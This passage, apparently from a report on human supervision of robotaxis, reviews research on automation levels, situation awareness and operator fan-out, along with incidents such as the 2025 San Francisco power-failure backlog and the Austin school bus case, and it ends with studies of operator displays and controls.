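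The meta-analysis measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if the score rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
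| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence for a loss of situation awareness is weaker than people sometimes suggest. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The reported one-sided p-value is just under 0.05, so a two-sided test would give about 0.10.

In experiments that compared software that interprets a situation with software that chooses what to do, the step from interpreting to choosing had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so this figure is uncertain. If the result holds for remote assistance, approving the ADS's plan could leave an operator less prepared for its mistakes than choosing a path with the help of a display that highlights the cyclist.

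In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern applied to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and those four showed little sign of the pattern. A study of air traffic controllers, for instance, found no effect of automation on any of the measures in the table.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

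Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A plant valve failed, but the software that guided the crews kept working. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews how important various readings were, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters and still not know whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. They added that the crews did rate out-of-the-loop problems as greater with more automation.

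The objection about the valve is probably the most important one for remote operation. A street can become difficult while the ADS works correctly, as when roadworks block a lane and the operator has to choose a route. The nuclear result suggests that good automation might help an experienced operator here. But the ADS can also fail, for example by classifying a casualty on the road as debris, and the experiment provides no evidence about such failures. Wickens and colleagues consider the effect in complex, realistic work an open question. A convincing test for robotaxis would need trained operators and an ADS that occasionally gives them wrong information.

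### Evidence from road vehicles

Drivers of partly automated cars also have long periods with little to do. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track and, as its title indicates, found more pronounced fatigue and underload in Level 3 driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found unsuitable workload during partly automated driving, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving.

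These drivers were inside the car, where they could feel it brake and had their own safety to think about. Remote operators might lose alertness sooner without those cues, but the car studies cannot show whether they do.

Evidence from full shifts of remote work is scarce. The Scania employees who supervised ten simulated trucks worked for about an hour and a half. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which also did not test a full shift, compared ways of guiding an automated vehicle past roadworks with 23 rather young participants, one monitor and one scenario, and calls for data on prolonged exposure. Sessions in Cummings and colleagues' study lasted four hours, half of an eight-hour shift, and MIT News mentions drone shifts of up to 12 hours. Predicting how well someone supervising driverless taxis detects problems in the seventh hour therefore means extrapolating far beyond these studies.

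### Watch continuously, or connect on request?

A company can have operators watch its vehicles all the time or connect them only when a vehicle requests help. Continuous watching plausibly helps an attentive operator with one vehicle, who would already know the scene when trouble starts. But Endsley and Kiris found that people can watch automation and still lose track of what its decisions mean, and participants in the drone experiment stopped watching for almost half the time. An operator monitoring ten vehicles may also have been looking at another one when the van pulled up.

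Much of the context is also short-lived. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to get a feel for a process that had developed over time. The relevant events around our van may have happened in the last minute, and an operator who has just connected may be able to see them by rewinding the video. Watching for longer would help more with problems that develop slowly, such as a car that has braked oddly at several junctions.

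Operators who connect only on request avoid the worst part of a long watch because they don't have to find the problem themselves. The drone experiment suggests that people can answer prompts even after hours of boredom, though operators may still be bored between requests. They also have to build up their picture of the scene from nothing when they connect. That may take seconds if the request includes a specific question, but minutes if it gives no cause, as in Scholtz and colleagues' field trials.

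The more serious weakness is that the ADS has to recognise when it needs help. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that need human help and the ADS recognises 990 of them. Operators who connect only on request will never see the other ten. If operators who monitored continuously detected problems as often as Mackworth's participants did after two hours, they would catch about seven of those ten. The real number would probably be lower, because Mackworth's participants watched a single dial and knew what to look for. An operator might notice a taxi that has stopped in the wrong place but miss one that is about to drive into a closed street.

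Software could find the stopped taxi more reliably than a tired person, for example by raising an alert whenever a car has not moved for three minutes. Bainbridge also wanted automatic alarms to detect rare faults, but she asked who would notice if the alarm failed. When operators connect only on request, the ADS is both the driver and the alarm, so the same mistake can cause the danger and prevent the request for help. For example, if the ADS wrongly predicts that people gathered around a casualty are about to move aside, the car may edge forward without requesting help.

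## How many vehicles can one person look after?

An operator who connects only when a car requests help can serve far more cars than one who has to watch them all. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one operator can serve before performance falls. Fan-out matters commercially because a taxi company that needed one operator per car would save little by removing the driver.

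### A simple formula

The simplest estimate of fan-out uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long one exchange with the operator takes. After helping one vehicle, the operator has a period of NT before that vehicle needs help again, which is long enough to help NT/IT others. Adding the first vehicle gives

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

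Suppose a robotaxi drives for 30 minutes between requests for help, and the operator takes 30 seconds to answer each one. The operator can help 60 other cars before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 61.

Those 30 seconds have to cover everything the operator does. If the operator needs another 20 seconds to understand each new scene, IT is 50 seconds and the fan-out falls to 37. Replacing the 20 seconds with the times from Scholtz and colleagues' field trials would give a fan-out of about 31 if the vehicle reported a failed plan and about 10 if it gave no cause.

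The formula suits remote assistance best. A remote driver who spends five minutes on each car would have a fan-out of seven, but could not leave the first car halfway past our double-parked van when a second one needed help. For remote monitoring, NT has to mean the longest time a car may go unobserved. An operator who looks at each car for five seconds every two minutes can cover at most 24 cars, and at that number would have no time to deal with any problem they notice.

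### Vehicles that wait

A fan-out of 61 also requires perfect timing, with each car needing help just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, vehicles have to wait for help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) extended the formula to include this lost time. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help, so a shuttle can stand for four minutes even when the operator is free.

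One can include both waits by adding their average lengths to IT. If each car in the first example spends 15 seconds in the queue and 25 seconds unnoticed, the sum is 70 seconds and the fan-out drops from 61 to about 27. A car in a queue takes none of the operator's time, so the lower figure limits how many cars one person can keep moving, not how much work that person can do.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with simulated drones. Course slides from MIT list 12 participants, nine of them pilots, in four groups that each used a different level of automation. When waiting time was included, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. Even under management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator objects and there should be little queueing, the number fell by 36 per cent.

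Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. The more useful result is that operators lost more time by failing to notice that a drone needed attention than by being busy. Remote assistants should lose less time this way, because software assigns each request to a free person. They still lose time when the ADS does not detect that it needs help.

### Moving from one vehicle to the next

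Psychologists have mostly measured how switching between tasks impairs performance using tasks much simpler than assessing road scenes. In Rogers and Monsell's 1995 experiments, people who alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits were slower just after each switch. Time to prepare reduced this delay but did not eliminate it.

Those delays were fractions of a second, and participants only had to change the rule they were applying. A remote operator also has to learn a new street, and people needed many seconds to take in even the simple motorway clips used by Lu and colleagues. Building a new picture of the scene therefore probably accounts for most of the time lost in a switch.

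How much situation awareness an operator loses when switching between vehicles also depends on when the switch happens. An assistant usually finishes with one car before the next request arrives, and can forget the first street. A person who monitors ten vehicles has to leave each one while its situation is still developing and remember to return to it. In both jobs, the operator could also mistakenly apply details from one street to the next. For example, an assistant who has just helped a car on a one-way street might not look for the bus approaching our van.

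### Why averages mislead

If each car in a fleet of 300 sends one request per hour, and answering a request takes 60 seconds on average, each car spends 59 minutes on its own for every minute of help. The fan-out is then 60, so five operators should be enough.

Five operators would be enough only if the requests arrived at even intervals and all took the same time to answer. Real requests bunch together by chance. When three arrive at once, cars may have to wait, and the five operators can never catch up because they have no spare time. The table shows the results of a standard queueing model, which assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently and that answering times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long.

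| Operators on duty | Share of time they are busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 35 s |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 10 s |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 3 s |

With seven operators, about a third of requests have to wait, and the average wait for those requests is 30 seconds. Keeping waits short therefore requires operators to be idle for much of the shift, which brings back the problem of boredom.

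If the cars send three times as many requests, fifteen arrive each minute, but seven operators can answer only seven, so in the model the queue grows by eight cars a minute without limit. In a real fleet, the queue would eventually stop growing, because a stuck car sends no new requests. If each car sends three requests per hour of driving, the queue levels off when 140 cars are moving and 160 are stuck, with an average wait of about 22 minutes. It would take 18 operators to bring the average wait back below ten seconds.

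The operators' load is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes, so twice as many requests that each take 50% longer have the same effect as three times as many requests. An event that makes streets confusing for the ADS may well also make them slower for a person to understand.

Sharing requests among more operators shortens the wait. With eight operators in a single pool, our 300 cars wait an average of 3 seconds. If a company splits the operators into two groups of four, each with half the requests, the average wait rises to 13 seconds, because one group may be idle while the other has a queue. Waymo requires agents to have a certificate for each type of request, which makes good sense for safety but splits the pool in a similar way.

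Remote driving produces longer waits because each session lasts longer. If the 300 cars needed a fifth as many sessions but each one lasted five minutes, the seven operators would be as busy as before, but the average wait would rise from 10 seconds to 49. *Non-technological challenges for the remote operation of automated vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) reviews the law on remote operation and models how many remote drivers a fleet would need. Any such prediction depends heavily on how often cars need help and for how long, and companies do not publish those figures.

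### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the ADS sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted this practice out of caution during its early deployment. The company wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and then a backlog.

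Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm.

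The cars waited because Waymo had designed them to stay put until an agent dealt with the request. Waymo's claim that its ADS resolves most requests before a person replies can still be true, because it covers requests of every kind. But an average over all requests can obscure one type for which the car depends on the operator's answer, and a power failure produces many requests of that type.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Together they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition, under which a car cannot proceed without outside help. However, more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total also includes ordinary traffic delays, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an operator. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for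 Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars stopped more than once, as a Waymo spokesperson explained to The Voice of San Francisco.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power failure, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents because staff put their normal duties first. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure.

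The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response.

Waymo has not published how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request. If all of them did and each request took 30 seconds to answer, requests spread evenly over 11 hours would have kept about five operators busy. If half of the requests had arrived within one hour, they would have kept about 29 operators busy during that hour.

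Even 29 is well below the 70 or so agents Waymo reported having on duty two months later, so something else probably added to the shortage. Requests from other cities would have occupied some agents, and other agents may have lacked the right certificate. Answers may also have taken longer than usual because the streets were congested and police officers were directing traffic at some junctions.

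A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an operator might have to free one car before another could move. The queueing model does not account for this because it treats every request as independent. Answering requests in order of arrival would also work poorly if the tenth car in the queue were blocking the other nine.

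Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. There is a good case for this, since Waymo had about five hours to withdraw cars or add staff between the first dark signals and the surge. Waymo's representatives said at a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that power returned later than the power company had estimated. But the software also contributed, because an ADS that needs confirmation at a dark signal will produce a surge of requests whenever a whole district loses power, however well managers respond.

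### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes to prevent another backlog. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. They can also mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also introduced a way to prioritise operational problems, trained its hotline staff further and improved its staffing for major incidents. It did not say how many people it had added.

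Reducing the number of requests is sensible because it works for a fleet of any size and takes effect faster than hiring. It raises NT in the fan-out formula. But each confirmation was also a check by a person, and without it the car relies entirely on its own assessment of the junction. Little is lost if agents almost never answered "no" at a dark signal, but Waymo has not published how often they did.

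Extra staff are harder to arrange. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage. This should work well for a busy Saturday evening, but such a forecast would not include a fire at a substation. At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management said that the company can add remote assistants as demand rises, but on 20 December it did not add them fast enough.

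### How many operators do companies use?

Some commercial plans have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. The best-known real figures are from Waymo, which had over 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. KQED reported that Waymo "employs" 70, but the on-duty figure comes from the company's letter to the senator, which is the better source. The difference is large, because filling 70 places for all 168 hours of a week takes about 290 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

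Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 cars per agent on duty. This ratio reflects how many agents Waymo chose to have on duty, not a measured limit on what one person can handle. Waymo has not disclosed how much worse its service would get with fewer agents. Some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. Agents return to a common pool after each request, so none of them is responsible for a particular set of 43 cars. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the most senior team also deals with collisions and the police.

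The number of trips per hour of agent duty is a slightly more informative measure. Waymo reported 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 for each hour that an agent was on duty. But a company could report the same figure either because its cars rarely need help or because its agents rush their answers. Waymo withheld its official ratio of operators to vehicles from the senator as confidential, and its representatives declined to give it at the San Francisco hearing.

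The other six companies did not give Senator Markey a ratio either. Tesla described a queue from which software assigns requests, but did not say how many people handle them. May Mobility wrote only that it employs a relatively small number of agents.

Zoox did explain that it tracks its operators' workload across its centres in real time. When they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. Offering fewer robotaxis shortens the queue by reducing demand, which would be useful on an ordinary busy evening, but it works more slowly once cars are already stuck. San Francisco received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

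## What has gone wrong on public roads?

In San Francisco, cars stood at dark junctions because answers from remote operators came too slowly. Three weeks later, a remote operator gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer. Investigators have published both the question and the reply, so the Austin case is unusually well documented.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence of events. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (hinged signs on the driver's side) extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound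 traffic. It has no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed in the westbound lane next to the bus. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

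The NTSB gives no clock times for the request or the reply, so it is unclear how long the agent looked at the scene. Some news coverage made claims that the NTSB did not. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB does not connect the two. The headline of a trade press article, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), stated a cause that the NTSB had not determined.

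The agent's answer was wrong. In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating why the agent gave that answer, and it had published no later findings by the end of November. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026.

### What the agent may have got wrong

A failure at any of the three levels of situation awareness could have produced the same "No".

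| Level | What the agent needed to know | A mistake that could lead to "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out | The agent did not see them, or looked at the wrong vehicle |
| Comprehension | The bus was loading children, so traffic had to wait | The agent saw the lights but took them for ordinary hazard lights |
| Projection | The signals would stay on until the children had boarded | The agent expected the bus to switch them off before the car reached it |

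The published facts make some explanations more likely than others, but they don't settle the matter.

The agent may have had a poor view. The first three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, and each could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The last car before the reply was on the other side of the Waymo, so it could not have blocked the view of the bus. The Waymo was also facing roughly east in clear weather about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun could have washed out the lights on the video. The NTSB has not published what this agent saw or whether they rewound the video.

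Network delay is a weaker explanation, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised it as a possible cause. The car drove past after the agent had replied, and the stop arms were still out, so a picture a second or two old would probably have shown the agent the same thing as a live one. A picture frozen before the arms came out could have misled the agent, but nobody has reported one.

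The senator's office also asked whether the agent held a U.S. driver's licence. The agent probably did, because the office found that the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could answer either. Someone reading quickly could also take "signals" to mean turn indicators. But an agent trained on this exact prompt might have found it clear, and the NTSB does not describe the training or the screen.

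The passing cars could also have influenced the agent. Traffic flowing past a bus usually means that the bus isn't signaling anyone to stop, but here every one of those drivers was breaking the law. The last event the NTSB mentions before the reply is another car passing, which fits this explanation, though the agent may not have paid any attention to the cars.

The agent may also have rushed. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average, and an agent who answers many similar questions may start to expect the usual answer. Nothing published shows how busy this agent was or how often the answer to this prompt is "No".

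A habit of approving whatever the ADS proposes does not explain this incident. The car had correctly stopped, and an agent who deferred to the ADS would have left it there.

### The software fault behind earlier violations

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses before, and the company attributed many of those incidents to software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

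Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. The ADS has features that keep it from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

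Waymo installed a fix for the fault between 5 and 17 November and later filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company linked 12 citations to the fault. The recall report does not mention remote assistance, so there is no basis for blaming remote agents for those violations.

The East Oltorf Street incident happened almost two months after Waymo had finished installing the correction. In the autumn cases the ADS had moved off on its own, whereas in January it did so after a person answered its query. The correction may have made the agents more important, since a car that no longer drives off to get out of the way needs some other trigger to proceed. This is speculation, because neither Waymo nor the NTSB has disclosed when the cars began sending agents this question.

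NHTSA had asked about the agents' role nearly six weeks before the incident. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo to describe what remote assistance does at stopped school buses and the criteria by which the ADS or an agent decides that a car may proceed. For each incident, it requested the time the car had asked for help and all video of the remote assistance. Waymo also had to explain how it designs changes to the agents' interface.

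The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported on 9 November 2026 that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, and opening one does not establish that the remedy failed. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo reported the remedy complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

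Those later incidents are particularly relevant to remote assistance because the software fault in the recall report may not explain them. They could involve wrong answers from agents, a different software fault, or a fix that didn't fully work. NHTSA plans to determine the causes, but it has not published how many involved an agent.

### Did the advice decide what the car did?

The Austin case is the clearest public test so far of the companies' assurance that an ADS can reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office concluded from the case that remote operators "command significant power" over the vehicles.

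The assurance may still hold for many other kinds of advice. On East Oltorf Street, the agent was answering the car's query about whether the signals were active. If the ADS was uncertain about that, it had little information to check the agent's "No" against.

A check for obstacles would probably not have helped either, because the path would have looked clear if the lane beside the bus was empty. In its recall report, Waymo defends its cars by writing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed buses. Those sensors offer some protection to a child who is already visible. But drivers have to wait at a school bus partly because a child may step out from in front of it, where an approaching driver or sensor may not see them in time.

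The agent's reply caused the violation if the car would otherwise have stayed until the stop arms folded in, but it mattered much less if the car would have driven on after a few seconds anyway. The NTSB's sequence of events suggests that the car would have stayed, since it stopped, sent the agent a question and waited for the reply before moving. The car behind the Waymo also went past, and the reply may have led to that too.

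Investigators could test this by running the recorded sensor data through the same software with the answer changed to "Yes" or left out. No one has published such a test, so for now the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the advice probably decided the outcome.

Critics and companies also disagree about what to call the agent's role. The agent was assisting under Shi and colleagues' test, because the answer was about what the car had sensed and the ADS did the steering and braking. Koopman's argument about the colour of a traffic light implies that an agent who reports whether a bus's signals are active is doing part of the driving. His article on the investigation, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, does not discuss remote assistance, and he wrote it before the agent's answer became public.

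"Advice" fairly describes the agent's influence over the car's path and speed, but if a one-word reply was enough to let the car proceed, the agent had more influence over whether it moved than that word suggests.

Koopman's article raises the more practical question of when a company should stop operating while it looks for a remedy. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and according to the district, Waymo refused. Pausing at those hours would have removed the risk from both wrong answers and faulty software, but riders would have lost the service twice a day.

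### Remote help after a collision

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The remote agent became involved after the impact, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling north at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but struck her near its right headlight, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

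*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) repeated regulators' early statement that the girl had come from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB concluded from video that the SUV was in a queue. Even people who study a street after the event can disagree about whether a vehicle is parked or waiting.

A remote person could hardly have prevented the collision. Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At a firm braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, that takes about 0.7 seconds, less than the one-second reaction time assumed for the remote driver in the stopping-distance example. A remote person would also have seen the girl late because of the video delay. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

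After the impact, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb north of the crash site. The car stayed there until the police arrived.

These tasks need a different kind of situation awareness from answering a question about a bus. The agent has to find out whether a collision has happened, whether anyone is hurt and where that person is. Before moving the car, the agent must also be sure that nobody is in front of it or underneath it. In Santa Monica the girl had walked to the east kerb, on the right of a northbound car, and there were other children nearby. An agent who connected after she had left the road would have needed to rewind the video or look to the side to find her.

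Moving a car too soon can be much worse than leaving it in the way. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's recall the following month concerned the collision-detection software, so the crash is not an example of remote operator error. But it shows why a remote operator needs to make sure nobody is under a car before telling it to pull over.

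The Santa Monica record suggests that the agent handled the situation sensibly, but the NTSB does not state how long the agent took to call 911, when the car moved, or what the agent could see. NHTSA is examining Waymo's response after the impact. It asked where any remote help was located and how much latency there was, which it had not asked in its December letter on school buses. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes those questions but not the answers.

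The clearest public example of a crash with a remote operator driving, rather than only advising the car, is a Tesla robotaxi that hit a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 mph. At that speed, the car would have moved only about 5 centimetres during a video delay of 300 milliseconds, so a misjudged gap or a blind spot seems a likelier cause than delay. However, the published description does not include what the operator saw. UA.News, which reported the crash, counted five Tesla robotaxi crashes during remote control.

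### Why these cases do not give an error rate

The public can't calculate the agents' error rate because it doesn't know how many questions they have answered or how many of the answers were wrong. Waymo says its cars have thousands of encounters with school buses each week, but it hasn't published how many of them lead to a question for an agent. One error would be a rate of 1 per cent if agents had answered 100 such questions, but 0.001 per cent if they had answered 100,000.

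Even an exact total would leave the error rate very uncertain. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, one observed error is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 errors over the same number of answers.

The observed errors are also a biased sample. The Austin case came to light in a school district whose buses carry cameras to record passing traffic. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on observers seeing the violations happen. An agent who wrongly tells a car that a lane is closed may cause only a short detour, which no camera or police officer would record. Citations miss some violations even at school buses. The first event linked to Waymo's software fault did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

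Counts of the violations vary by date and source. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 documented incidents in Austin by late November. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives 24 by mid-January. For Atlanta, The Straits Times reported six and Blad reported nine. NHTSA's filing on the recall query marks its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author had read the filing.

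The comparison with human drivers is disputed as well. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident its cars performed better around school buses than people, and said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A fair comparison would have to count how often each group meets a stopped bus. It would still measure the ADS and the remote agents together, so it could not distinguish an agent's wrong answer from a software fault.

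The video that NHTSA requested from Waymo could show why particular agents made mistakes but not how often agents make them, because it covers only incidents and leaves out the occasions when an agent answered correctly. To measure the error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of all the vehicle requests that agents answered and compare each answer with the recording of the scene.

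## Which displays and controls help the operator?

The agent in Austin had to judge a street from a screen and answer a question that someone else had worded. Better training might have prevented the wrong answer, but so might a clearer picture or a clearer question, and a company can change the picture and the question for all its operators at once.

### What operators need to know

For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and colleagues in Munich first asked nine experts to rate 57 pieces of information that an operator's screen could show. The experts rated each item for every stage of a session, and separately for remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver who is passing our double-parked van needs to see the car's speed and front-wheel angle all the time, while a remote assistant who approves the ADS's planned path mainly needs to see that path.

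For remote assistance, the experts gave low ratings to an explanation from the ADS and to a confidence score. They may have thought that the video usually makes the problem obvious. It often does when there is a van in the road, but in Scholtz and colleagues' field trials, operators needed more than five times as long when the vehicle gave no reason for its request. Experts' ratings are good for listing items that might help, but they can't show which ones improve an operator's answers.

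The Munich group then built two versions of an assistance screen. One showed the same items throughout, and the other changed them from stage to stage. Thirty-six people clicked through both versions online. They rated the usability of both as good, but the changing version scored significantly higher and they finished faster with it. However, everyone used the two versions in the same order, so practice could explain the difference. The test also had no moving traffic, so it can't show whether hiding an item would make an operator miss something.

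Interviews tend to produce more requirements than a screen can hold. Graf and Hussmann's *User Requirements for Remote Teleoperation-based Interfaces* (2020) collected 80 statements about what operators need for situation awareness. People from industry later helped reduce these to 20, including a view all around the vehicle, its position, its faults and the local traffic rules. Even 20 items are a lot to take in if the operator is supposed to respond within seconds.

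### Ways of acting on the vehicle

An operator who has understood the street still has to get the car past the van. The table shows five ways to do it.

| Method | What the operator does | What the ADS still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Turns the wheel and works the pedals until the car is past | Little or nothing |
| Drawing a path | Drags a line around the van | Follow the line, control the speed and avoid collisions |
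| Setting waypoints | Clicks a few points beside the van | Join the points, then do the same |
| Choosing a command | Presses a button such as "Bypass from Left" | Work out a path and drive it |
| Confirming a proposal | Approves a path that the ADS suggests | Find a suitable path before it asks |

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley and colleagues compared three of these methods: drawing a path with the mouse, setting waypoints, and choosing from up to three paths that the car proposed. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and new to remote control, guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road, which they viewed from above. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had two minutes to get them all through.

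| | Choosing a proposed path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs needed per car, without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload, on 20-point scales (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |

Participants left the most requests unresolved when they drew paths, especially with four cars waiting. Cars also waited longest for attention with this method, and the shortest time when participants chose a proposed path. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

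The cars stayed closer to the middle of their lanes when participants chose a proposed path. If each car covered the full 600 metres, the reported totals imply an average deviation of about 16 centimetres, compared with 22 for the other two methods. Colley and colleagues treat staying near the middle of the lane as a partial sign of situation awareness, which they did not measure with a dedicated scale. It is a poor sign here because the proposed paths probably ran along the lanes, so a participant who picked one without looking at the traffic would have scored well.

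The comparison also favoured proposals more fundamentally because, as the paper acknowledges, the simulated car always offered at least one path that worked. A real ADS may ask for help because it cannot find a workable path, or it may propose a bad one. The researchers therefore recommend proposals as the normal method and waypoints as the alternative, which seems right. The comparison also left out network delay.

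The paper's suggestion that two requests at once may be close to ideal is doubtful. It is based on the claim that people were most satisfied with two, but lower scores on the satisfaction scale are better, and two requests scored significantly higher than one. The printed value for two requests may lack a minus sign, since it is hard to reconcile with the other averages, but two requests would still score worse than one if the sign were added.

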